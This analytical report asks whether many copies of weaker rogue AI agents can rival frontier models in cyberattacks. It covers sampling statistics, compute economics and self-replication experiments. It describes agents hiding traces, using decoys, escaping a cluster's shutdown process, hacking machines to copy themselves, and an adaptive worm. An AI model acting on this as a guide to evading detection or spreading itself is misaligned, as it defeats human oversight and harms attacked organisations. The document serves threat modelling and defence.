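In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave an open-weight DeepSeek model up to 250 tries at fixing real software bugs. The share of bugs it fixed at least once rose from 15.9 per cent with one try to 56 per cent with 250, so the weaker model overtook the best system of the time, which fixed 43 per cent with one try. But with *p* at 15.9 per cent, the formula predicts 58 per cent after only five tries, whereas five tries fixed 29.6 per cent in a cost comparison on the same benchmark.

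The formula fails here because 15.9 per cent is an average over easy and hard bugs. Suppose a model always solves one of two problems and never solves the other. Its average is 50 per cent, so the formula predicts a 99.9 per cent success rate after ten tries, but the model will still have solved only one of the two. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that a prediction based on the average is an upper limit on the true success rate, and that the two are equal only if every problem is equally hard.

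*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that a small Llama model solved mathematics problems 27 per cent of the time on average. If it had the same chance on every problem, it would solve 96 per cent of them within ten tries. Its success rates on the individual problems imply only 61 per cent, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a different model gave limited help because the two models mostly failed on the same problems, with a correlation of 0.80 between their success rates.

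Returns from extra tries also diminish faster than the formula suggests. Under a common assumption about how difficulty varies, Bay and Yearick show that the share of problems still unsolved after *n* tries falls roughly as *n*^(−α). The exponent α is small if many of the problems are nearly impossible for the model. If α is 0.3, halving the number of unsolved problems takes about ten times as many tries.

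A newer model gained almost nothing from going beyond eight tries. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, found that OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 nano fixed 67.0 per cent of the bugs in a benchmark with one try. At least one of eight tries was right for 79.0 per cent, and sixteen tries raised this only to 79.2. This plateau doesn't prove that the remaining bugs are what they call blind spots, problems that a model has no chance of solving. In a more extreme case, Brown and colleagues had found that the older Pythia models solved none of a set of programming problems even with 10,000 tries each.

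Single-try benchmarks can therefore be misleading about a contest between many copies. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that training can raise a model's success rate on one try while reducing the share of problems it solves at least once in 256 tries. If a frontier model's lead comes partly from such training, a large population of weaker agents may be closer to it than the scores suggest. The gap could also be wider than the scores suggest if the weaker model has more problems that it fails on every try.

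### Knowing which try worked

Repeated tries are useful only if someone can tell which one succeeded. When Brown and colleagues increased a small model's tries at each mathematics problem from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9 to 98.4 per cent. But when they had to choose one answer, by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, accuracy rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent. Similarly, in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), doubling the number of tries from 8 to 16 raised the share of problems with at least one right answer from 60 to 69 per cent, but the accuracy of the chosen answer stayed at about 38 per cent.

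Voting fails when a model's most common answer is wrong, because more tries make that answer more likely to win. Using a checker to select answers is limited by the checker's errors. Suppose that 1 per cent of a model's tries are right, and the checker accepts 95 per cent of the right ones and 5 per cent of the wrong ones. Only 16 per cent of the accepted tries are then right, and more tries don't change this share. Adding more checkers may not help much, because they make the same mistakes. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems were each accepted by at least six of eight models acting as judges.

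This problem is usually worse for the hunters than for the agents. An agent that breaks into a payroll database can confirm that it succeeded by reading the salaries, but a hunter that flags an account as rogue gets no such confirmation.

Better information can help more than extra checkers. In one of Sunkaraneni and colleagues' experiments, a model compared proposed bug fixes in pairs. Its advantage over chance rose from 4 to 9 percentage points when it could also read the rest of the program. According to their formula, the error bound after *r* independent votes shrinks as exp(−2*r*σ²), where σ is the advantage. Cutting the bound by a factor of 100 would take about 1,440 votes with the 4-point advantage and 285 with the 9-point advantage. Similarly, access to a cloud provider's records might help as much as adding many more hunters.

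### Tries that raise alarms

The formula also assumes that failure costs nothing. Suppose instead that each failed try has a chance *r* of setting off an alarm that locks the attacker out for good. Each try then ends the attack with a success (probability *p*) or a lockout (probability (1 − *p*)*r*), or leaves the attacker free to try again. With unlimited tries, the chance of eventual success is

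*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*).

Suppose 20 per cent of failures lead to a lockout, and a model keeps trying until it gets in or is locked out. A model that succeeds in 10 per cent of tries then gets in 36 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for a model that succeeds in 65 per cent of tries. If more than about 6 per cent of failures lead to a lockout, the weaker model's overall chance of getting in is lower than the stronger model's chance on a single try.

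"The Last Ones" has no defenders and doesn't penalise alerts, so it can't be used to estimate *r*. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology argued in September 2026 that the year's "rogue" agents were incompetent at hiding their traces. This suggests that *r* is high for now, though agents that expected to be hunted might be more careful.

An attacker can avoid much of this problem by moving to another target after each failure. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI makes such attacks profitable even with a low success rate, because an extra attempt costs almost nothing. A model that succeeds against 10 per cent of targets needs about 1,000 tries to achieve 100 break-ins, while one that succeeds against 65 per cent needs about 154. The weaker model needs 6.5 times as many tries, as in the linear law, and its blind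 spots matter less because the attacker can settle for whichever targets are easy. But *AI as Normal Technology* points out that cybercriminals usually have more trouble turning a break-in into money than breaking in.

### Groups that share the work

So far each copy has worked alone and started from the beginning. Agents that cooperate can do better by checking each other's work and retrying only the step that failed. Suppose a model completes a 32-step attack 10 per cent of the time, and every step is equally hard. Its chance of success at each step is then 0.1^(1/32), or 93 per cent. If a second agent notices every failure and tries that step once more, the chance per step rises to 99.5 per cent and the chance of completing the attack to 86 per cent. The retries add only about 7 per cent more work per step, whereas copies working separately would need 19 full attempts to reach the same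 chance of success.

Real attacks are less favourable to the group. GLM-5.2 tended to stall after step 11 of "The Last Ones", so the steps are not equally hard for it, and a second copy would probably get stuck there too. The group also has to notice a failure and undo its effects before trying again.

Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested a simple group of model calls, in which some proposed bug fixes, others rejected bad ones and others compared the rest. With eight proposals per bug, this raised GPT-5.4 nano's result from 67.0 to 76.4 per cent. The same approach raised accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 48.8 to 71.2 per cent. On hard formal proofs, the result rose from 19.5 to 25.0 per cent, which could be chance. These experiments mostly tested choosing between finished answers, so they are weak evidence about long attacks.

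Iyengar cites studies of larger groups as showing that results depend on the harness and on how different the agents are, as well as on their number. This puts a population of identical copies at a disadvantage. Hundreds of OpenAI agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, but it is hard to say how much their number helped without the same attack by a single agent for comparison.

### What cheap copies cost

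Weaker models are often cheaper, so the same money buys more tries. AISI used developers' advertised rates to calculate the price of a 100-million-token run on its cyber ranges. It also compared the cost per task within pairs of models, using tasks that both models always solved.

| Model | 100-million-token run | Per task that both models always solved |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | About $85 | $15.17 |
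| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 | About $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosting companies, so actual costs may differ. At these prices, one Opus run costs as much as 71 DeepSeek runs but fewer than two GLM-5.2 runs. Suppose a stronger model also cost $85 per run and completed a range 65 per cent of the time. For the same money, DeepSeek V4-Pro would be as likely to complete the range at least once if 1.5 per cent of its runs succeeded, while GLM-5.2 would need about 43 per cent to succeed. The earlier successes on "The Last Ones" that UK AISI and CAISI mention were all by closed models, so there is no sign that DeepSeek V4-Pro would succeed there even 1.5 per cent of the time.

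In Brown and colleagues' 2024 cost comparison, five tries by the DeepSeek model fixed more bugs than one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and cost $10.80 instead of $51. In 2026, Sunkaraneni and colleagues' system of GPT-5.4 nano calls fixed 76.2 per cent of bugs at $1.10 each, almost the same as the 76.4 per cent and $1.05 reported for Claude Opus 4.5. This second comparison wasn't controlled, but it shows that generating and checking many answers can cost as much as using a small model saves.

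A rogue agent on hijacked machines doesn't pay for tokens, but it generates them slowly. At the speed of Anthropic's television boxes, a million tokens would take a month, and many attacks would be out of date by then.

Defenders can also run many copies of a weaker model. They can use DeepSeek to sort through millions of accounts and save a frontier model for the doubtful ones, while an agent confined to open-weight models can't call on the frontier model. Repeated attempts also suit a defender testing its own network, because it won't be locked out for setting off alarms. If each try has a 10 per cent chance of finding a particular hole, 44 tries have a 99 per cent chance of finding it. With 20 such holes, the defender has an 82 per cent chance of finding them all, but a single missed hole may be enough for an attacker.

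Copies of the same model share blind spots, which helps defenders. A hospital that attacks its own network with the open-weight model that rogue agents are likely to use will tend to find the security holes they would find. Zhuo and colleagues recommend this kind of testing, with the attacking agents confined to audited cyber ranges. The testing protects the hospital only if someone repairs the holes before the rogue agents attack.

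### One success or no failures

Many weaker copies can make up for lower capability when one success is enough, success is obvious, and failed attempts do little to set the agents back. Examples include looking for a cloud company that will open an account without checking identity and scanning thousands of neglected websites for a known flaw. More copies may not help with writing a new browser exploit, because a model that lacks the necessary skill may fail every time.

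Earning money depends on the total rather than on a single success. *Can AI Quantity Beat AI Quality* (Calcagni, 2024) compares *N* simple AIs that each have a chance *p* of stealing one coin with a single advanced AI that has a chance *q* of stealing *C* coins. The simple AIs steal more on average if *Np* is larger than *Cq*. Before costs, a thousand agents that each earn a dollar a day do as well as one that earns a thousand dollars a day. But the model leaves out the computing that each agent has to pay for. If that costs more than a dollar a day per agent, adding agents increases the loss.

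Running more copies can make it harder for rogue agents to stay hidden. Suppose each copy has a 0.1 per cent chance per week of making a mistake that identifies it. Ten copies have a 99 per cent chance of getting through the week without a mistake, but a thousand have only a 37 per cent chance. If the copies share habits, a single mistake can expose them all, so to keep the overall risk the same, each of the thousand would have to make mistakes about a hundredth as often.

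Having many copies could still help the agents hide if they used some as decoys. ScienceBlog reports that RAND expects armies to use AI to coordinate swarms of decoys, and that no amount of computing is guaranteed to combine evidence from many sensors in time. Rogue agents might likewise set up thousands of suspicious but harmless accounts to keep investigators busy. But defenders with a stronger model would sort through the accounts faster, and a decoy with the same model and harness as the agents behind it could reveal their habits.

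## What extra computing at run time adds for each side

Both rogue agents and defenders can also use computing power to make each attempt longer. Defenders as a group have far more computing power, so this could favour them, but only if long attempts work better than short ones and defenders use a reasonable share of that power for defence.

### How a model uses a larger budget

A model can use extra computing to reason for longer or make more attempts. It can also search over partial solutions and check the results, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes. For example, an agent attacking a web server can start five different attacks, test how far each one gets and continue with the best two.

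Evaluators usually measure the budget in tokens, counting both what the model reads and what it writes. A long task soon produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the harness replaces older messages with a summary. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the harness did this whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens.

A large computing budget helps most when the agent can check its work. McFadyen and colleagues let six models keep submitting answers to expert-level exam questions. The extra answers raised the success rate by 25 percentage points when the models learned whether each one was right, but by only 9 points when they did not. On a set of medical conversations, all six models stopped improving within 16,000 tokens. Attackers may therefore gain more from large computing budgets than hunters, who rarely get clear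 feedback.

### Trading training for run time

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how far run-time computing can replace training. He trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, and varied how many positions they examined before each move. A program with a tenth of its opponent's training needed about 15 times as much computing per move to play equally well. At that rate, one with a hundredth of the training would need about 225 times as much. But each program's strength followed an S-shaped curve as it searched more positions, so beyond some point further searching added little.

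Ten times as much training added about 500 points on a chess-style rating scale, which implies that ten times as much run-time computing would add about 425. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gives a baseline for language models, in which independent attempts gain exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in computing. An agent that gains less than that by continuing would do better to start again.

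AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) comes closest to giving an exchange rate for language models. It measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened the 80 per cent horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14. The same increase lengthened another recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to 4 hours.

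If its horizon kept growing at the same rate, the second model would need six to eight times as many tokens to match the best models. It would need about 16 million tokens to match their results with 2.5 million, and about 400 million to match their results with 50 million. AISI had earlier found that the frontier horizon doubled every 4.7 months at a budget of 2.5 million tokens. At that rate, the threefold gap at that budget represents about seven months of progress, similar to the lag of open-weight models on long attacks.

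A rogue agent might therefore make up for a typical lag by using six to eight times as many tokens on each task as a defender. This estimate is rough because the longest task in AISI's suite takes 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation, and because open-weight models may not use large token budgets as well as closed ones do.

### Where the hacking curves flatten

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled, so equal gains take ever more tokens. If each doubling adds 4 points, going from 2 million to 64 million tokens adds 20 points, but the next 20 points require about 2 billion tokens. Still, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost only about $10 on average. About 8 per cent of the tasks needed more than 10 million tokens.

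Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a 2025 study by the evaluation organisation METR, found that most models stopped improving far below their token limits. By 2026, the best models were much better at keeping track of a long task and recovering from mistakes.

McFadyen and colleagues report results for five closed models on the cyber range "The Last Ones", with up to 100 million tokens per run. Three were still improving at the limit, while the oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, had levelled off for different reasons. Sonnet 4.5 apparently lacked the ability to go further, whereas Mythos Preview had already completed most of the attack. No model that AISI tested finished the range with fewer than 30 million tokens.

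Open-weight models did worse with a large token budget than their early progress suggested. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model AISI tested, but stalled after step 11, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Sonnet 4.5. An attacker who judged GLM-5.2 by its first seven steps would have greatly overestimated the benefit of giving it more tokens.

A larger token budget also raised performance in Lyptus Research's study of offensive hacking. GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50 per cent horizon of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens per task and 10.5 hours with 10 million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. However, according to a summary of the study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, the researchers repeated only the tasks the model had failed, so some of the gain may come from having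 a second try. A fairer comparison would run every task afresh at both budgets.

Stronger models generally seem to get more from each token. AISI found that frontier models improved about 60 per cent faster over the past year with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If a rogue agent's lag leaves it with half the frontier's horizon at the smaller budget, the same lag would leave it with about a third at the larger one.

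*AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026) reports a similar result outside hacking, in a test where agents lay out electronic circuits. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 with 11.2 million tokens per task, while the open-weight GLM-5.3 scored only 0.48 with 34.5 million, about three times as many.

More time doesn't necessarily give a model new abilities. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 broke 61 weakened encryption algorithms with two hours per task and 75 with sixteen hours. The model mostly used the extra time to build and run its attacks rather than think of better ones.

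One long run can also be better than several short ones. When McFadyen and colleagues split a fixed budget of 10 million tokens among ten runs, the success rate on command-line tasks rose from 65.7 to 72.0 per cent, but only because the budget was large enough to give each run a useful amount. On some benchmarks, the newest models did worse when they split their budget. A fleet of slow machines that can complete only short runs therefore can't fully replace a few fast ones.

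### Investigation gains less than attack

Most of this evidence is about attacking. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested both sides of security work with the same basic harness. The attacking agents had to solve 39 hacking challenges, and the defending agents had to search a fictional company's records to answer 31 questions about attacks on it.

DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.1 per cent of the hacking challenges with a spending limit of $0.80 per challenge, and 86.4 per cent with a limit of $2.10. In the investigations, doubling its limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0 to 73.9 per cent, although it made 11 per cent more searches and other tool calls. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 93.9 per cent with the $2.10 limit and made about a seventh as many calls as DeepSeek. Opus chose better searches, and DeepSeek could not make up for that by running more.

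The comparison isn't quite fair, because the two tests covered different ranges of spending, and DeepSeek might have improved at investigation between $0.80 and $2.10. The investigation questions have also been public for years, and some models could answer many of them without looking at the records. But if the difference is real, extra computing mainly helps defenders investigate more cases, while their better models help them investigate each one well. Rogue agents that attack could gain more from extra computing on each target.

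### A data centre against 1,000 processors

Suppose rogue agents control 1,000 data-centre processors and the defenders have one large AI data centre with 500,000 of the same kind. The defenders have a 500 to 1 advantage, but most of their processors will be serving customers or training new models. The rogue agents can't put everything into attacks either. If they use half of their processors to earn money and manage their accounts, they have 500 left for attacks.

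We also assume that one processor running a model like GLM-5.2 gets through 100 million tokens a day. This is plausible because renting a processor at $2 an hour costs $48 a day, close to the $46 that AISI calculated for a 100-million-token run with GLM-5.2. A run of the same length with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85, so we assume that a frontier model needs about 1.85 times as much computing per token (85/46). This ratio is only a rough guide because prices also reflect profits and discounts.

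The rogue fleet can then make 500 long attack runs a day. The number of runs the defenders can make depends on how much of the data centre they can use.

| Share used for defence | Processors | Frontier-model runs a day | Defenders' runs per rogue run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 500,000 | 270,000 | 540 |
| 10 per cent | 50,000 | 27,000 | 54 |
| 1 per cent | 5,000 | 2,700 | 5.4 |
| 0.1 per cent | 500 | 270 | 0.54 |

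The two sides are level when defence gets just under 0.2 per cent of the data centre. Even 1 per cent may be optimistic in ordinary times, because a company earns nothing from processors it uses to hunt rogue agents. In an emergency it might use many more, and other data centres could contribute.

The figures also depend on the frontier model agreeing to do the work, and Claude Fable 5 refused every one of Kassianik and colleagues' hacking challenges. The rogue fleet may also be unrealistically large. Renting it at $2 an hour per processor would cost $17.5 million a year, so the agents would need a large income or a lot of stolen computing power.

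### The cost of defending everything

A large total amount of computing may not help defenders much if they have to spread it across many systems. Withers (2025) argues in *Tipping the Scales*, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, that rising run-time costs could favour attackers. Ordinary security software costs almost nothing to run on one more computer, but an advanced AI model needs more computing for each additional system it protects. Defenders may not be able to afford the best model everywhere, while an attacker can concentrate on one target.

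In the example above, suppose defenders have 1 per cent of the data centre and divide it equally among 10,000 organisations. Each organisation gets one long run about every four days. If the rogue fleet uses all 500 of its daily runs to attack one organisation, it has about 1,850 times as many runs that day as the organisation's average daily share. A capability lead worth six to eight times the tokens is far too small to make up for this gap. More generally, if defenders have *R* times as many runs in total as the attacker and must protect *n* targets equally, the attacker can use *n*/*R* times as many runs against one target as defenders can use to protect it.

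But defensive work accumulates. Each organisation receives about 99 runs over a year. If it repairs what they find and its network changes little, one day of concentrated attack amounts to 500 runs against 99, or about 5 to 1. The defenders' better model could roughly make up for that. But if the attackers spend ten days on the same target, the ratio rises to about 50 to 1. Real networks also change often enough to create new vulnerabilities.

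Extra runs may also help the attackers little if every run stalls at the same step. Withers' argument is therefore strongest against attackers whose models keep improving with more computing, and at present these are mostly closed frontier models.

Shared software changes the calculation even more. Suppose the 10,000 organisations all depend on the same 100 programs, and defenders use their 2,700 daily runs to look for flaws in them. Each program gets 27 runs a day, or nearly 10,000 a year, and every user benefits from each repair. The rogue fleet would have to spend almost 20 days on one program to match a year of defensive work on it. Withers accepts that defenders can share tools and information about threats in ways that secretive attackers often can't. However, shared software also helps an attacker who finds a flaw first, because the flaw works against every organisation that hasn't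 yet installed a repair.

Some weaknesses are specific to one organisation, such as a badly chosen combination of access permissions, but finding them need not be expensive. AISI describes a five-step attack that would have let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data on a shared system. One frontier model found it for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project cost less than £1,000. Checking all 10,000 organisations at that price would cost less than £10 million, although more complicated networks might cost more to search.

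The price of a given level of AI capability has also fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020, according to Withers. At that rate, a run that costs $85 today would cost about $27 in six months. Defenders could then afford to test many more systems with today's best model, around the time open-weight models might catch up with it. They would still need a newer model to prepare for what comes next, and the newest models remain expensive.

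More computing can speed up only some parts of defence. *Cyber risk is going to peak*, a paper by the investment firm Activant Capital, points out that it helps both sides find flaws and helps defenders decide which ones matter most. But defenders also have to find out who owns the faulty code, get approval for a change and check that it works. If these steps take a month, finding a flaw in one hour instead of ten barely shortens the total time.

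The cost argument can also work against rogue agents. They have to protect all their accounts and servers, while defenders can concentrate on a single flaw in the harness that every copy uses. With 1 per cent of the data centre, defenders could use 2,700 runs a day to look for one. Even if the agents stopped all their attacks, they would have only 500 runs a day to find and repair flaws in their own software.

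A rogue agent also doesn't need to defeat a particular organisation to survive. If it only wants another server, it can try thousands of poorly protected ones and spend very little on each. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists the freedom to choose targets as an advantage for attackers, but it also lists advantages for defenders, who can observe their own networks and outnumber attackers. Withers' argument applies mainly to important targets that attract expensive, persistent attacks, so it is more relevant to the harm rogue agents could do than to whether they survive.

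### Can a better harness replace a better model?

A harness affects how well a model uses the computing it is given. One harness might divide a program into small parts, send each to a separate copy of the model and test every suspected flaw automatically. An ordinary harness might leave the model to plan this itself.

*Benchmarks as Software* (2026) found that giving agents more time removed most of the difference between harnesses on a set of command-line tasks. The better harness mainly made the model faster. That speed could still matter a great deal to a rogue agent, which may have slow machines or only a few days before its provider closes its account.

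Two teams described in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) spent about 500 hours and 17 hours building their harnesses. Even 500 hours is far less work than training a frontier model, and once someone publishes a good harness, rogue agents can copy it in seconds.

Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* goes further, claiming that small, cheap open models with sophisticated harnesses can match frontier models. Its main example is the Czech company Aisle, which it says reproduced Mythos Preview's results in finding software flaws with a smaller, cheaper model and a more sophisticated harness. If this were true in general, defenders' better models would give them little advantage, at least in finding flaws.

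The article doesn't describe how Aisle set up its test, and the set-up could greatly affect the result. If the testers gave the small model only the piece of code that contained a known flaw, they had already done much of the search. Recognising a flaw in 50 lines of code is much easier than finding it in a million.

A fair test also has to count false alarms. If a small model wrongly flags 5 per cent of the functions that have no flaws in a program with 10,000 functions, someone has about 500 false reports to check, unless the harness can test each one automatically. Even if the small model found real flaws, that would not show that it could turn them into working exploits or carry out a long attack.

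Defenders can use a good harness too, so it narrows their lead only if it helps the weaker model more, for instance by doing planning that the stronger model could do by itself. AISI used the same type of harness for all its models and still found that newer ones gained more from large budgets, although it couldn't separate the two effects precisely. To test Aisle's claim properly, researchers could give a small model and Mythos Preview the same harness, the same complete programs and the same amount of money, then compare how many real flaws each one finds and how many false reports people have to check.

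## Experiments with agents that copy themselves

In laboratory tests, models well behind the frontier have copied themselves from machine to machine. The targets were easy, researchers had prepared the harnesses, and nobody tried to find the copies. These experiments are still the best evidence of how much relying on a weaker model would limit a population of rogue agents, because they show which steps such models fail at.

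### Copying without breaking in

Early experiments gave the agent access to the machine where it had to install its copy. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reported that existing models could already copy themselves under these conditions. A 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen succeeded in 70 per cent of attempts. At about the same time, AISI concluded from its RepliBench tests that frontier models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but those tests also covered obtaining machines, stealing weights and keeping access.

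*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents respond when an automated process keeps shutting down their copies. Each agent ran as a service on a cluster, a group of machines on which software starts and stops programs automatically. The researchers gave the agent permission to start programs there and told it to keep its service available. They also warned it that the cluster might reduce the number of running copies, which the process then did repeatedly. The agent had to work out for itself that the process would also remove any copies it added to the same service. To succeed, it had to set up a separate service that the process did not touch.

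Of 21 model variants, 18 started at least one extra copy in some of their runs, but only seven ever escaped by setting up a separate service. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 70 per cent of runs, the open-weight DeepSeek-V3 in 50 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 in 40 per cent. OpenAI's o4-mini started extra copies in every run but never escaped. Gemini 2.5 Flash started more than three copies in 80 per cent of its runs but escaped in only 20 per cent, and a defender could easily notice that many copies.

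Most of these models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so newer ones would probably do better. The percentages are all multiples of ten, which suggests only ten runs per model. The test is also weak evidence of whether agents would try to survive unprompted, since the researchers had told them to keep the service running. And an agent that "escaped" was still on the same cluster, where an administrator could have deleted it. Even so, a simple automatic process stopped most of the models.

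### Palisade's hacking test

In May 2026, the research lab Palisade added the step of breaking into the target machine. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) put an agent on one simulated machine and a website with a security flaw on another. The agent had to take over the second machine, copy a model and its harness there, and start the copy. An attempt succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

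The researchers told the agent which machine to attack and what to do after breaking in. They supplied the harness and ordinary software tools, and made sure the target had processors that could run the model. The target's website had one fairly easy flaw and no defences, and the login details for the machine hosting it were stored where an intruder could reach them. The agent had to find the flaw, choose a way to exploit it, obtain the login details and decide how to transfer and install the model.

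| Model | Weights | Runs without a refusal | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Closed | 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Closed | 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Closed | 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Closed | 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Closed | 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Open | 47 | 19% |
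| Qwen3.5-35B | Open | 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Open | 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 48 | 33% |

The rise from 6 to 81 per cent in less than a year came from better system administration after the break-in, not from better hacking. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but then usually failed to transfer the model. Opus 4.5 also got in every time and transferred the model in 32 of 37 runs, but in most of those 32 it couldn't get the copy to work. Opus 4.6 was much better at both transferring the model and getting the copy to work. Training a model to install software for customers therefore also teaches it skills it would use to copy itself.

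The closed models had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead of copying themselves. Air and colleagues ran the closed models to estimate what open-weight models will be able to do once they catch up. GLM-5.2, which did about as well as Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow hacking tasks, came out a month later. An agent running GLM-5.2 might copy itself about as reliably, though it would need much larger machines.

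Air and colleagues' claim that Qwen3.6-27B already matches GPT-5.4 rests on a weak comparison. The Qwen models handed the copying to a second agent that started with an empty memory, whereas GPT-5.4 did everything in one session and had to install a model several times larger. There were also so few runs that the true success rate of either model could be anywhere from about 20 to 50 per cent.

The comparison between Qwen models is fairer. Qwen3.5-35B never produced a working copy, while its successor of the same size did so in 13 per cent of runs. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B did better than a model more than four times its size. Small models are improving quickly at this task. But in October, Anthropic's researchers still found that models under 30 billion parameters struggled to complete the whole copying sequence, so Qwen3.6-27B's success may depend on how easy Palisade's targets were.

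All these percentages exclude runs in which the model refused. Qwen3.5-122B refused 77 of 124 times, and counting those runs as failures would lower its success rate to 7 per cent. Excluding refusals makes sense for a rogue agent on an open-weight model, because anyone with the weights can train them away. But an agent that rents a hosted model can't do this, and GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time.

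### From one copy to 13,000

Air and colleagues also tested whether copies of Qwen3.5-122B could copy themselves, by letting each new copy attack another machine with a different kind of flaw. The success rate was 19 per cent for the original, 9 per cent for its copies and 6 per cent for the copies' copies. If each model had only one try, about one chain in 900 would complete all three stages. The decline may be due to harder targets rather than worse copies, since the weights were the same throughout.

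In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a rented machine in Canada and copied itself to the United States, then Finland, then India. The whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first prompt. The researchers had rented all four machines and set up each one to lead to the next, so the agent did not search for victims on its own. At a success rate of 33 per cent per step, about one chain in 27 would make all three copies without retries. The demonstration shows how quickly a population of agents could spread over several jurisdictions, which would make it harder for any one government to shut the population down.

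The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* describes a public simulator that Palisade built from these results, in which Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets and applies the measured success rates and copying times throughout. Palisade calls the result an upper limit because a real agent would have to find vulnerable machines with powerful enough processors, and good defences would stop most attempts immediately.

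A rough calculation gives the same number. According to Air and colleagues, each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes. If every copy makes one attempt every 45 minutes and 81 per cent succeed, the population multiplies by 1.81 each time. Twelve hours contain 16 such rounds, and

1.81¹⁶ ≈ 13,000.

After about 20 hours, the copies would need more processors than exist. Each copy of Qwen3.5-122B ran on two, and Nvidia shipped an estimated 15 to 20 million data-centre processors in four years, according to the worm study discussed below.

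The simulator also seems to treat every copy as if it were as capable as Opus, although the copies in the experiment ran Qwen3.5-122B. With that model's 19 per cent success rate, 16 rounds would produce about 16 copies instead of 13,000, and with Qwen3.6-27B's 33 per cent, about 100. Small differences in capability greatly change the size of a population that grows without limit.

To shrink a population of copies growing at the Opus rate, defenders would have to remove the average copy within about an hour and a quarter. At the rate of the weaker model, Qwen3.5-122B, they would have a little over four hours. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. Defenders that slow would lose to either model if targets really were unlimited.

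Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes an outside expert who considered the threat probably less urgent for now than ransomware or stolen passwords. Air and colleagues' agents copied themselves because a prompt told them to, and AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own evaluations.

### A worm that runs on one processor

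A computer worm is malicious software that spreads through a network by copying itself. Traditional worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so defenders can stop them by patching the flaws those attacks use. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a worm that uses a language model to work out a new attack for each machine.

The researchers chose a model small enough to run on a single data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, so that the worm could run on more of the machines it seized and no provider could cut it off. They did not train the model further. It came out in 2025, so it was at least five months old, and it was much smaller than the frontier models of the time.

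The test network had 33 simulated machines, including Linux and Windows computers and household-style devices such as a camera. The researchers gave every machine at least one flaw, taken from published lists of flaws that criminals exploit and mistakes that companies often make. Any machine could reach any other. In each of 15 runs, they started one agent on one machine and left it alone for seven days.

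On average, the worm correctly identified flaws on 31.3 machines, gained administrator access to 23.1 and copied itself to 20.4, or 62 per cent of the network. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations. About 44 per cent of individual break-in attempts succeeded, and most failures came from errors in the attack code rather than a bad choice of attack. Other copies could retry the same machine, so repetition partly made up for the model's unreliability. The worm's spread slowed as only the difficult machines remained, which is consistent with some targets being beyond a model's ability however often it tries.

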